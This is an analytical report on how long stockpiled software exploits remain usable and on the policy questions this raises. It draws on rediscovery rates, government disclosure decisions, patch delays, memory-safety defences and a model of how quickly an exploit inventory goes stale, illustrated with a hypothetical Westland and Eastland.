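| Bilge and Dumitras | A malicious file first appears in the records | The flaw becomes public | Mean of 312 days |
| Jibunoh and colleagues | Probably when defenders find the flaw | The vendor releases a patch | Median of 9 days |

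The two studies of attacks also leave out every flaw that nobody caught an attacker using. Neither study would have included Westland's exploit if Westland had stored it or used it unnoticed. The studies help estimate how long an exploit lasts in use, but a stockpile consists largely of exploits that their owner has not used yet. Ablon and Bogart's data are much better for estimating how long stockpiled exploits last, despite coming from a single group, because they include unused exploits and flaws that were still secret.

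These lifetimes predate large-scale AI bug finding. Ablon and Bogart's data end in 2016 and Herr and colleagues' in 2017, when people using much simpler tools did most of the searching. Jibunoh and colleagues used attack records that run to 2025, but they note that Anthropic's Mythos model has since found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 6.9-year figure, which is evidence of how long exploits used to last, as a forecast.

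### How governments decide what to keep

The immediate use of these numbers in 2017 was in a dispute about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under this process, when a US agency knows of a software flaw that the vendor doesn't, officials from several agencies weigh the government's interest in getting it patched against its interest in exploiting it. If they decide to tell the vendor, the government gradually loses the use of the exploit as people install the patch. Otherwise the agency can keep using the exploit, but everyone who runs the software, including Americans, remains exposed.

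The government first acknowledged the process in 2014, after allegations that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions that officials consider, which Ablon and Bogart reproduce. To judge the danger of leaving a flaw open, officials ask how widely important systems use the software, how much harm an enemy or criminal could do, and whether the government would notice if someone else exploited the flaw. They also ask how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it has another way to get it. Finally, they consider whether they could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it, whether anyone could fix it, and how likely someone else is to discover it.

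The answer to that last question depends on the collision rate. Suppose that over a year, an enemy who found the DocketBox flaw could do Westland ten times as much harm as the exploit is worth to Westland. If the enemy has a 5.7 percent chance of finding it, the expected harm is 0.57 times the exploit's value, and Westland gains by keeping the flaw secret. If the chance is 21.9 percent, the rate for Android, the expected harm is 2.19 times the exploit's value, and Westland should disclose. The calculation is crude, but it shows why people argued over differences of a few percentage points.

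Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, used Ablon and Bogart's results to defend the VEP. Privacy advocates rarely saw the government disclose a flaw, so they suspected that officials favoured secrecy. Clary replied that if different parties rarely find the same flaw, and flaws stay secret for years, officials who weigh both sides honestly will seldom choose disclosure. A low disclosure rate would then not show that the process was biased, and the case for the proposed reforms would be weaker.

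The actual disclosure rate is hard to interpret. In slides for a 2017 conference panel, Herr, Ablon and colleagues put the share disclosed since 2014 at more than 91 percent, without explaining what the figure counts. The rest could be a handful of flaws or hundreds, and could include most of the valuable ones.

Ablon and Bogart give two possible reasons for a low collision rate, and either could support secrecy. If flaws are plentiful, different people find different ones, and patching one does little to protect the public because an attacker can find another. If flaws are scarce and hard to find, an enemy is unlikely to come across the same one. But the first reason also supports disclosure, because if Westland can easily find another flaw in DocketBox, it loses little by disclosing the one it has.

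### The danger that remains

Critics of stockpiling reply that a small risk for each flaw can add up to a large risk for the public. If Westland keeps 50 flaws and outsiders find 5.7 percent of them a year, they will find about three a year on average. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that they find at least one in a given year is about 95 percent. Each flaw could affect everyone who uses the program. Those people did not agree to the risk and can't protect themselves against a flaw they have never heard of. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that some people would accept secrecy only if they were confident that nobody else would find the flaw.

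CyberScoop reported Herr's view that the government should keep fewer flaws or review its decisions more strictly, given how often his team had found that flaws were rediscovered. He and his colleagues accepted that their rates may not apply to an agency's stock. But the agencies have not published their own rates, so the public has to rely on officials' judgment of the risk.

The collision rate also doesn't account for theft. Clary concedes that a stolen exploit can endanger the public even if nobody would ever have rediscovered the flaw. For example, the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA exploit EternalBlue, which the WannaCry worm then used. Long exploit lifetimes make stockpiling more attractive, but they also increase this danger, because a large stock kept for many years gives thieves more to steal and more time to steal it.

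Disclosure also carries a risk for the public, because attackers learn about the flaw too. For the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied, the number of attacks grew 2 to 100,000 times after disclosure. Before disclosure, most of the attacks had reached only a few computers. Disclosure protects people who install the patch promptly, but for a time it can leave everyone else in more danger than before.

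## Old exploits that still work because systems are not patched

Exploits can remain useful after disclosure, and Bilge and Dumitras saw attacks rise once a flaw became public. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes findings from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. They found that attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and that it becomes less useful as owners patch more systems. An exploit therefore loses value after disclosure over a period that depends on the patch lag.

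### Where the time goes

Eastland's transport ministry took five months to install Norwell's patch for DocketBox, though nobody involved was lazy. In September its security staff read the announcement and looked for every server that ran the program. In October they tested the patch on a spare machine and found that it broke the link to the ministry's archive. Norwell sent a corrected version in November. The ministry allows no changes to its systems in December, when it closes its accounts, and the staff could not arrange an evening to take DocketBox offline until February.

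A large company can fail to patch a known flaw because it doesn't find every copy of the affected program. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how this happened at Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. On 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, a component for building web applications. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers began their attack through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the attack and shut the application down. The company had relied on employees to remember which software ran where, although an audit years earlier had recommended an inventory.

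Downtime matters even more for some equipment. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) compares patching times for 52 flaws that attackers have used. (Qualys sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.) For laptops and other office computers, the median was consistently under 14 days. It was 125 days for a flaw in the WebLogic application server and 232 days for one in Cisco's network operating system. A laptop can restart overnight, but restarting a central router may disconnect a whole organisation, so staff must wait for an agreed maintenance period. They also often do the work by hand. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network also have strict uptime requirements, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), and many organisations have no record of owning them.

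Industrial equipment can take even longer to patch. A water utility may run its pumps around the clock and save all updates for a planned annual shutdown. It may also need the equipment's maker to confirm first that a patch won't disrupt the controls. Some small controllers and sensors can't be updated, so the owner has to replace them or keep attackers from reaching them. Flaws in unsupported products, known as "forever day" flaws, usually never get a patch.

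Many organisations do not aim to patch quickly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, which the NSA built for a flaw in Windows file sharing, is the best-known example of an exploit that did most of its damage after the patch. Murphy and Stone note that the NSA knew about the flaw for years and possibly used it. After learning that someone had stolen its tools, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, making EternalBlue an n-day exploit. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

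WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines on the network. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The US government blamed North Korea. Any computer with the March patch was immune to EternalBlue, so Murphy and Stone think it is misleading to call WannaCry a zero-day attack. But Windows XP users had no free patch until after the outbreak began, because Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014.

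NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. It started in Ukraine with a tampered update to an accounting program, then spread through company networks around the world and destroyed data. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya is weaker evidence about patch lag than WannaCry because it used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue, so it could also infect patched computers. But one unpatched computer could put patched computers on the same network at risk.

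The patch reduced the number of computers on which EternalBlue worked, but the leak let more people use it. Until 14 April, the only known holders were the NSA and the thieves. Within eleven weeks, two other states had apparently put it into worms. EternalBlue had only just become available to North Korea, but it had already lost most of its value to the NSA, since careful targets had installed the patch and everyone else's security staff knew what to look for.

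An exploit can spread this way without a leak. Follina was a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. According to Qualys, hackers linked to China used it against Tibetan organisations in the weeks before its disclosure in 2022. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware groups and other criminals used it later. The average affected organisation started with about 400 vulnerable machines, had patched just over half of them after 23 days, and still had about 15 to patch after a year.

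### How long patching takes

The main figures on patch lag concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, maintained by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In February 2026 it had 1,517 entries, about 0.5 percent of all published vulnerabilities.

These entries range from new flaws to very old ones. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days for a flaw to enter the catalogue in 2025 and a mean of 28.5 days, which is higher because some flaws took much longer. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes that CISA also keeps adding flaws that attackers have exploited months or years after the patch. However, the age of the catalogue's entries is a poor guide to which flaws attackers favour now. Entries normally stay on the list, so their average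 age would rise even if attackers used only new flaws.

The American telecoms company Verizon uses the catalogue in its yearly study of security breaches. Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31 percent of the breaches in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), more than through stolen passwords. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26 percent of the KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reported.

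Qualys supplied data for Verizon's study, yet its own median time to patch is 9 days. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon measures the time until a flaw is fully patched. Suppose the ministry has ten DocketBox servers and patches six of them on day 9, three on day 20 and the last on day 43. The median is 9 days and the mean is 15.7, but Westland could still get in on day 42. Verizon's figure is more useful to an attacker who needs only one way in.

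Qualys also calculated how many cases remained open at various times after CISA listed the flaw:

| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

These percentages are more informative than the mean time from detecting a flaw to fixing it, because that mean covers only the machines that somebody eventually patched. Its fall from 32 days to 23.6 between 2024 and 2025 may therefore overstate progress.

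The last row suggests that some exploits will keep working on some systems almost indefinitely. In the final 84 days of the year, the share of cases still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points, from 9.7% to 9.0%. Qualys attributes the remaining cases to old systems, unclear ownership and limits on downtime. It also cautions that flaws listed late in the period were observed for less time, so the one-year figures are less certain than the others.

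In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, blames the worse results of 2025 on the number of cases, which rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached a limit only automation can overcome. Qualys sells that automation, and its own figures only partly support the argument. The number of cases more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and organisations still patched faster. Volume may well be part of the explanation, but one bad year isn't enough to show that manual patching has reached a limit.

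### What a negative time-to-exploit means

Time-to-exploit often appears beside these numbers, but it doesn't measure slow patching. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, calculates it as the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

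An average below zero means that attacks typically began before there was a patch to install. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. They first use seven of them 19 days before the patch and three of them 21 days after it. The mean is

(7 × (−19) + 3 × 21) / 10 = −7 days

and the median is −19. Neither figure depends on how long anyone took to install the patches. If every organisation had installed every patch at once, the three later attacks would have failed and might never have entered the data. The mean would then have dropped to −19 days, even though everyone was safer.

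Mandiant's average time-to-exploit can fall because attackers use more zero-days, because investigators get better at spotting them, or because attackers exploit published flaws sooner. In 2023, when the average was five days, 97 of the 138 flaws in the data were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Attackers were most likely to first exploit the n-days within a month of the patch. The dates are also rough because, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes, victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

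Other trackers get very different results. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the time from public disclosure to the first observed attack fell from 745 days to 44 in six years. Zero Day Clock, a website that follows the same trend, counts negative values as zero when calculating a median, so its median can never be negative. All these series have fallen, but subtracting a number in one from a number in another makes no sense.

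Faster patching cannot prevent first attacks that come by the day a flaw is disclosed, so the gap between a negative time-to-exploit and the 43 days for full patching does not mean that defenders are 50 days too slow. Qualys comes close to this mistake when it calculates that organisations patched 88 percent of its 52 flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, because attackers had used 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure. The other 23 are a better test of patching. On Qualys's numbers, attackers exploited about 17 of them before the average organisation had patched. One was the WebLogic flaw, which attackers first used 71 days after disclosure, while the average organisation took 242 days to install the patch.

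A flaw is also usually exploited more than once. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before its patch came out in July 2025, and that three more did so afterwards. Mandiant's average includes only the first of these attacks. The attacks after the patch succeeded because the targets had not installed it.

### Why expiry depends on the target

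An exploit that fails against a well-run ministry can still work against a water utility in the same country. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that depend on old software and have few security staff. They argue that most trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious harm because vulnerable organisations outnumber the skilled people who could attack them. They expect AI to remove that protection, partly by turning published flaws into working exploits faster.

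Those who think arsenals are transitory can reply that the targets states care about most also patch fastest. Some evidence supports this. In 2025, organisations had already fixed 12.1 percent of Qualys's cases before CISA listed the flaw, which Abbasi credits to a well-run minority that acts on early warnings. The Five Eyes found that zero-days let attackers reach higher-priority targets, and attackers would have little reason to use expensive exploits there if old ones worked just as well.

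But a target's importance doesn't guarantee quick patching. Equifax was slow to patch even though it held financial records on much of the American population and had its own security department. In Qualys's data, the devices that took longest to patch were network equipment and central servers, which spies and saboteurs have good reason to target. Power and water companies matter greatly in a war, and much of their equipment is hard to update. The reply is probably right about a defence ministry's office computers, but it is much less reliable for the systems that keep a country running.

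An old exploit's usefulness also depends on whether the attacker can choose another victim. Suppose 500 organisations run DocketBox and 9 percent of them, or 45, still haven't installed the patch after a year. A criminal gang can attack any of the 45. Westland wants to get into the transport ministry, which installed the patch in February, so its exploit no longer works there. If Westland later needs to get into the water utility, which is among the 45, the exploit becomes useful again. Westland would also have less reason to save it for a crisis than when the flaw was secret. Norwell has already released the patch, so using the exploit would reveal very little, and investigators would have to consider every other group that could have copied it.

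## How software hardening makes whole classes of exploits expire

Norwell's patch removes one flaw from DocketBox. A mitigation leaves flaws in place but blocks a step that many exploits rely on, so it can stop exploits for flaws nobody has reported, including flaws in other companies' programs. A new mitigation in an operating system could disable much of Westland's stock of exploits on every computer with that mitigation.

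Engineers designed most of these defences to stop memory corruption. A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. Suppose DocketBox sets aside a block of 100 characters for each title, and the check the Norwell programmer forgot was on the title's length. A title of 300 characters then overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This is called a buffer overflow. In a related mistake, called a use-after-free, a program keeps using a block after giving it up, when an attacker may already have put something else there. Either mistake can let an attacker take control of the program.

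Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* notes that the known spyware chains against iPhones, Windows and Android all use memory-safety flaws, which are usually interchangeable. If a vendor patches one flaw, the spyware maker can often replace it with another and keep the rest of the chain, but a defence that works against the whole class also blocks the replacements.

### The main defences and how attackers responded

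In the simplest attack, the overlong title contains instructions that the exploit makes DocketBox run. Non-executable memory prevents this by marking the areas that hold data, so the processor won't run anything stored there. Attackers responded by making a program run pieces of its own code in an order that its programmers never intended.

To do that, an attacker has to know where the code is in memory. Address randomisation loads it in a different place each time, so an attacker who guesses will usually crash the program. Attackers began looking for a second flaw that would reveal the location, and many attacks that had needed one flaw now needed two.

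In BUSBY's files, Ablon and Bogart saw that mitigations introduced around 2007 shifted the balance between the group's exploits for buffer overflows on the stack, where a program keeps short-lived data, and on the heap, where it keeps data that may have to last longer. But BUSBY went on producing exploits, and exploit lifetimes did not change significantly from year to year. A mitigation can disable an exploit while its flaw stays secret, so this doesn't mean that the mitigations failed. The loss of an exploit may be temporary, and Ablon and Bogart advise attackers to re-examine flaws that once seemed unexploitable.

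Sandboxing confines a program to a sealed-off compartment because an attacker will sometimes take control of it. Browsers do this when they process web pages. Attackers increasingly escape through flaws outside the sandbox's own code. Charrier and colleagues found that the browser escapes discovered in 2025 all used flaws in the operating system or in components tied to the device's hardware, such as graphics software.

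Control-flow checks limit where a program can jump next, which makes it harder to run its code in an unintended order. Some attackers now change the data the program uses to make decisions instead. Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced with its A12 chip in 2018, protects the stored addresses that a program follows. The chip adds a cryptographic signature to an address and checks it before use, so a forged address fails. Attackers then had to obtain valid signatures or find a way around them. Apple acknowledges that small timing differences in its first version could reveal a valid signature.

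Memory tagging acts earlier, when the corruption happens. The chip gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program can use the block only with a matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so when the 300-character title runs into the next block, the tags don't match and the program stops. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which catches use-after-free mistakes.

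The chip designer Arm published a specification for memory tagging in 2019. Apple judged it too weak for live defence, partly because one of its modes reported a mismatch only after a delay that an attacker could use. The two companies produced a stronger version in 2022. Apple built it into the iPhone 17 in 2025 as part of Memory Integrity Enforcement, which checks tags immediately and keeps different types of data apart in memory. The system can still miss an overflow that stays within a single block, though Apple says such flaws are extremely rare.

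### What Apple's defence did to known exploit chains

Apple's attack team spent five years trying to defeat the new defence. The team took exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to make them work on protected devices. Apple published results for six of these chains, and the defence stopped all six. The team could not repair any of them by swapping in new flaws, because the defence blocked too many of the intermediate steps. The team also tried recent flaws that seemed likely to survive, with the same result.

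Apple was testing its own product, but its claim has some outside support. Elcomsoft sells software that extracts data from phones, so it has an incentive to advertise success. Yet it acknowledges in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction tool works on devices with older Apple chips and fails on those with the A19 and M5, which have the new defence.

Tests on old exploit chains are less informative about what attackers will build next, because attackers choose a tool that is good enough for the defences they expect and would have used a different one against a better-protected target. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) paraphrases interviews in which Mark Dowd, whose former company supplied exploits to governments, makes this point.

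Researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws in the Mac operating system on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May they had an exploit that worked on an M5 computer with Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. Calif believes this was the first public exploit of its kind. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif says getting past the new defence also took human expertise. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published about two months after the demonstration, reports that Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6.

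The defence disabled the known chains, but a skilled team had a new one less than eight months after the defence launched. Ellis cautions against reading too much into such an early success, because bypassing a year-old mitigation is weaker evidence of failure than bypassing one the vendor has had five years to improve. For a state with a stockpile, the loss of existing chains may matter more than the new bypass. If Westland had built its iPhone chains before the iPhone 17 came out, it would probably have needed new ones to reach any target who bought that phone.

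### Languages that prevent the flaws

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Apple's Swift prevent most memory corruption through language rules and automatic checks. In C and C++, programmers have to get the memory handling right themselves.

Android has used Rust since 2021, according to Consumer Reports' *Apple's New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*. Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025.

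Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the rates of memory-safety flaws in the languages: about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++, based on Google's past data, and an estimated 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. With only one case, the true rate could be about 1.1 per million, but that would still be roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A bigger uncertainty is that people have had much longer to search the older code, so more flaws may yet turn up in the Rust code.

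Writing new code in Rust reduces the supply of replacement exploits, but it does not disable the ones Westland already has, because the old code is still there. A vendor can also rewrite old components, as Google did with the parts of its browser that read PNG images and web fonts. Any exploit that depended on a memory flaw in the old version then stops working on updated browsers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA renewed their push for memory-safe languages in June 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching*.

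Vander Stoep argues that having fewer flaws also makes the other defences more effective, because attackers get past those defences by combining flaws. Android's hardened memory allocator, the software that hands out blocks of memory, made Google's one Rust flaw impossible to exploit.

### Why longer chains are more fragile

Each extra flaw that an attack needs is another way for it to fail. The Trident chain, which the Pegasus spyware used against iPhones, had three memory-safety flaws, according to Consumer Reports. Suppose Westland has a chain of three exploits, and each has a 0.87 chance of surviving the year, which is about what Ablon and Bogart's average lifetime implies. If the losses are independent, the chance that the whole chain survives is

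0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.66

Westland has about a one in three chance of losing the three-exploit chain within a year, compared with about one in eight for a single exploit. At that rate, the average life falls from 6.9 years for one exploit to 2.3 years for a chain of three and 1.4 years for a chain of five. Actual lifetimes are probably shorter on a well-defended phone, because the annual survival rate of 0.87 per exploit doesn't account for mitigations or code changes.

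Owners of exploits can protect themselves against patches by keeping spares. The Atlantic Council writes that the Israeli spyware company NSO Group reportedly held several zero-day exploits and cycled through them as vendors released patches. The table shows how much spares could help Westland. The last column adds a 10 percent annual chance that a new mitigation defeats every chain of this type.

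| What Westland holds | Exploits | Chance of a working chain after a year | With the risk of a new mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of three | 3 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Two separate chains whose parts don't fit together | 6 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| One chain with an interchangeable spare for each part | 6 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Interchangeable spares are very effective against patches, since Westland loses the chain only if both exploits for the same step fail. They help much less against a mitigation, because the new defence would disable the spares too. However many Westland buys, its chance of having a working chain can't rise above 0.90. Apple's tests suggest this is a realistic worry. Apple says that in the chains that remain possible, breaking one step often ruins the whole attack, and the attackers then have to start again with entirely new flaws.

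Spares also cost money to maintain. Ellis argues that on well-defended devices, within 12 to 18 months, keeping a chain working through each update costs more than finding and building it did. Ellis gives no data for this estimate, but the reasoning is sound because the owner has to retest every part, including the spares, whenever the vendor changes the software.

Breaking an exploit chain does not necessarily free the devices it has already compromised. In October 2026, Calif demonstrated a chain that gave it full control of an iPhone 18 Pro and survived a restart, the first such demonstration on a current iPhone since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). Apple released iOS 27.2 later that month, and Calif said the update closed most of the flaws the chain used. In November, Calif demonstrated another attack, on a phone running an earlier version with Lockdown Mode, Apple's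 strictest security setting, switched on. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the phone remained compromised after updating to iOS 27.2 because the update did not fix the flaw that let the attackers keep their access. It was unclear whether the same attack could break into a phone that already had the update.

### Less protected products and older hardware

Attackers can also choose a product with weaker defences. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, of which 43 were in enterprise technology, the software and equipment that organisations use. That was a record, up from 36 of 78 the year before. About half of the 43 were in security and networking products. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the total, a historic low, which they take as a sign that hardening works. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some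 browser attacks may have gone unseen.

Hardening is probably only part of the reason for the shift. Security and networking devices give attackers access to a whole organisation, and most can't run the monitoring software that would catch an intruder. Their flaws are also often simple. Some products treat part of a user's input as a command, and others fail to check whether a user is allowed to do something. Memory tagging and Rust do little to prevent such mistakes. Memory corruption accounted for roughly 35 percent of the 90 zero-days in the 2025 count, so a perfect defence against it would still have left almost 60.

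The total is also a poor measure of whether hardening works. Attackers used 15 zero-days against mobile operating systems in 2025, up from 9 in 2024, partly because several chains needed three or more flaws. Better defences can raise the count by forcing attackers to use more exploits for the same result.

Even a modern phone may include poorly hardened software. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks on an image-reading library that Samsung had built without control-flow checks and did not run in its own sandbox. The attackers needed only one flaw to reach all the pictures and videos on the phone.

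Memory tagging needs a chip that supports it, so older devices can't get this defence. Even a fully updated iPhone 16 lacks it. Memory tagging therefore spreads only as fast as people replace their phones, which usually takes years longer than installing a patch. The first public iOS 26 jailbreak, a tool that uses exploits to remove Apple's restrictions, took 326 days to appear. On iOS 26, it works only with the first two releases and only on devices with A12 or A13 chips, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026).

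Those two chips also have a flaw that no update can remove, because it is in the start-up code that Apple builds permanently into the chip. Researchers published the details in June 2026, according to *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026). If Eastland's transport minister buys a new phone every year, Westland may have to rebuild its chain each time Apple improves the hardware. An exploit for the start-up flaw, however, will work against the minister's driver for as long as the driver keeps using a phone from 2019.

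## How fast a count of exploits goes out of date

Westland may hold some exploits that last for years and others that fail at the next software update. The faster the whole stock loses exploits on average, the sooner a count of it goes out of date. A simple model illustrates this with round numbers, which are not estimates of any real arsenal.

### Additions and losses

Suppose Westland adds r working exploits a year, and its loss rate is λ, the share of the stock that stops working per year. If it holds S exploits, the stock changes at the rate

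dS/dt = r − λS

A bigger stock loses more exploits each year, so growth slows until losses equal additions. Setting dS/dt to zero gives the steady stock:

S = r/λ

The steady stock of exploits is the number added each year multiplied by their average life in years, 1/λ.

Frei (2013) used the same reasoning in *The Known Unknowns* to estimate how many exploits were secretly in circulation. About half a dozen specialist firms could together supply 100 exploits a year. Frei assumed that each would stay secret for 312 days, so about 85 would be in circulation on any given day. But 312 days is the average length of an attack, not the time an exploit is stored. If exploits instead lasted 6.9 years, the average in BUSBY, the same supply would build up to 690.

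The formula comes reasonably close to Frei's data on two programmes that bought flaws and reported them to vendors, even though the stock rose and fell during the period. From 2010 to 2012 the programmes published 1,026 flaws, or 342 a year, after keeping each one private for an average of 187 days. The formula predicts a stock of 175 private flaws, and the actual daily average was 152. For five large vendors it predicts 62, and the actual average was 58.

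Holding r constant also assumes that Westland won't run out of flaws to find. In older models of flaw discovery, a program has a fixed number of flaws, so discoveries slow down as fewer remain. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead allows for new releases that add flaws. A constant r is plausible for software that its makers keep changing, but less so for an abandoned product.

### Two arsenals that lose 20 exploits a year

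Both cases use r = 20, close to the roughly 22 vulnerabilities a year that BUSBY found from 2007 to 2011. In the first case, exploits last 6.9 years on average, so λ is about 0.145. In the second, they last six months on average, so λ is 2. At that rate, Westland loses twice its stock in a year, which is possible because it keeps replacing what it loses.

Now suppose Westland declares a list of everything it holds. New exploits can't join an old list, so r drops out of the equation, and the share of the list that still works after t years is

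e^(−λt)

| | Average life of 6.9 years | Average life of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate λ | 0.145 | 2 |
| Steady stock | 138 | 10 |
| Exploits lost and replaced each year | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the list still working after six months | 93% | 37% |
| Share of the list still working after a year | 87% | 14% |

Both arsenals lose 20 exploits a year, so either can fairly be called constantly depleted, and their owners need equally productive researchers to keep them the same size. But after six months, a list of the first arsenal is still a good guide, while a list of the second is mostly wrong. Constant depletion therefore doesn't show that a count goes out of date quickly, because that depends on λ.

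### A stale list and a stale total

Both arsenals can stay the same size while their contents change. After six months, the larger arsenal has lost about 10 of its 138 listed exploits and gained about 10 that aren't on the list. The smaller one has lost about six of its 10 and gained about six new ones.

An agreement that caps the total would allow this turnover, but it would also let Westland replace ten minor exploits with ten that could shut down Eastland's power grid. An agreement based on a list would reveal such a change if Westland kept the list up to date. But if the list were old, inspectors couldn't easily tell a new exploit from one that Westland had hidden. If Westland had left five exploits off the larger arsenal's list, inspectors could mistake them for some of the ten legitimate additions.

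Totals vary too, even when r and λ are constant. If discoveries and losses happen independently and at random, the standard deviation of the total is roughly the square root of its average, or about 12 for the larger arsenal and 3 for the smaller. For Westland to stay under a cap 95 percent of the time without discarding anything, the cap would have to be about 14 percent above its average stock for the larger arsenal and 50 percent above it for the smaller.

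If a ban on adding exploits brought r to zero, the smaller arsenal would halve in about four months and the larger one in nearly five years.

### How long a list stays accurate

Suppose the parties will accept a list as long as no more than a share ε of its entries have stopped working. They need 1 − e^(−λt) to be no greater than ε, so the longest they can wait before updating the list is

t = −ln(1 − ε)/λ

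The list reaches an error of 10 percent after about nine months in the first case and 19 days in the second. This error counts only dead entries. If the stock stays the same size, the list also omits about as many new exploits. Given Ablon and Bogart's confidence interval for λ, the nine-month figure could be anywhere from about seven to eleven months.

Other evidence suggests rates between the two cases. Healey (2016), who studied the US government's stock with a class at Columbia University, assumed that half of all unused zero-days would be lost in about 12 months, which makes λ about 0.69 per year.

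A more recent test comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026). AI models searched a December 2025 version of the core of the Windows operating system for flaws and showed that they could crash it. In the September 2026 version, 110 of the 248 findings, or 44 percent, still caused a crash. If the losses came at a constant rate over those nine months, λ was about 1.1.

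| Basis for the loss rate | λ | Steady stock if r = 20 | Time until 10% of a list is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart's average life | 0.145 | 138 | 9 months |
| Healey's half-life for unused zero-days | 0.69 | 29 | 8 weeks |
| Windows crashes found by AI | 1.1 | 18 | 5 weeks |
| Frei's 312 days | 1.17 | 17 | 33 days |
| Average life of six months | 2 | 10 | 19 days |

The Windows result is the only one of these based on flaws from the past year, but it probably overstates the losses from a state's stock. Other people with similar tools can also find the flaws that an AI model can find, and a state has reason to keep flaws that are harder to find. Turning a crash into a finished exploit also takes much more work.

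An average life of six months looks extremely short for exploits that nobody has detected in use. The survey *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to vendors. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. If fixes take that long and reports are the only cause of loss, a six-month life requires someone else to find and report a typical flaw within about three months of Westland finding it. Code changes and mitigations could also shorten an exploit's life. But since vendors' median response time has hardly changed, any recent rise in λ would have to come mainly from code changes and mitigations, or from people reporting more of the flaws that states hold.

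Outsiders may take a long time to notice such a rise. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found no change in zero-day attacks on the products of firms in Project Glasswing, which gives them access to advanced AI for finding flaws. But before the project began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in its first six months. The firms also had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would have been hard to detect.

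### When the loss rate isn't constant

A list of mostly new exploits goes out of date sooner because young exploits fail faster than average. About 21 percent of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's survival table became public in their first year. At that rate, a list of only new exploits would reach a 10 percent error in a little over five months instead of nine.

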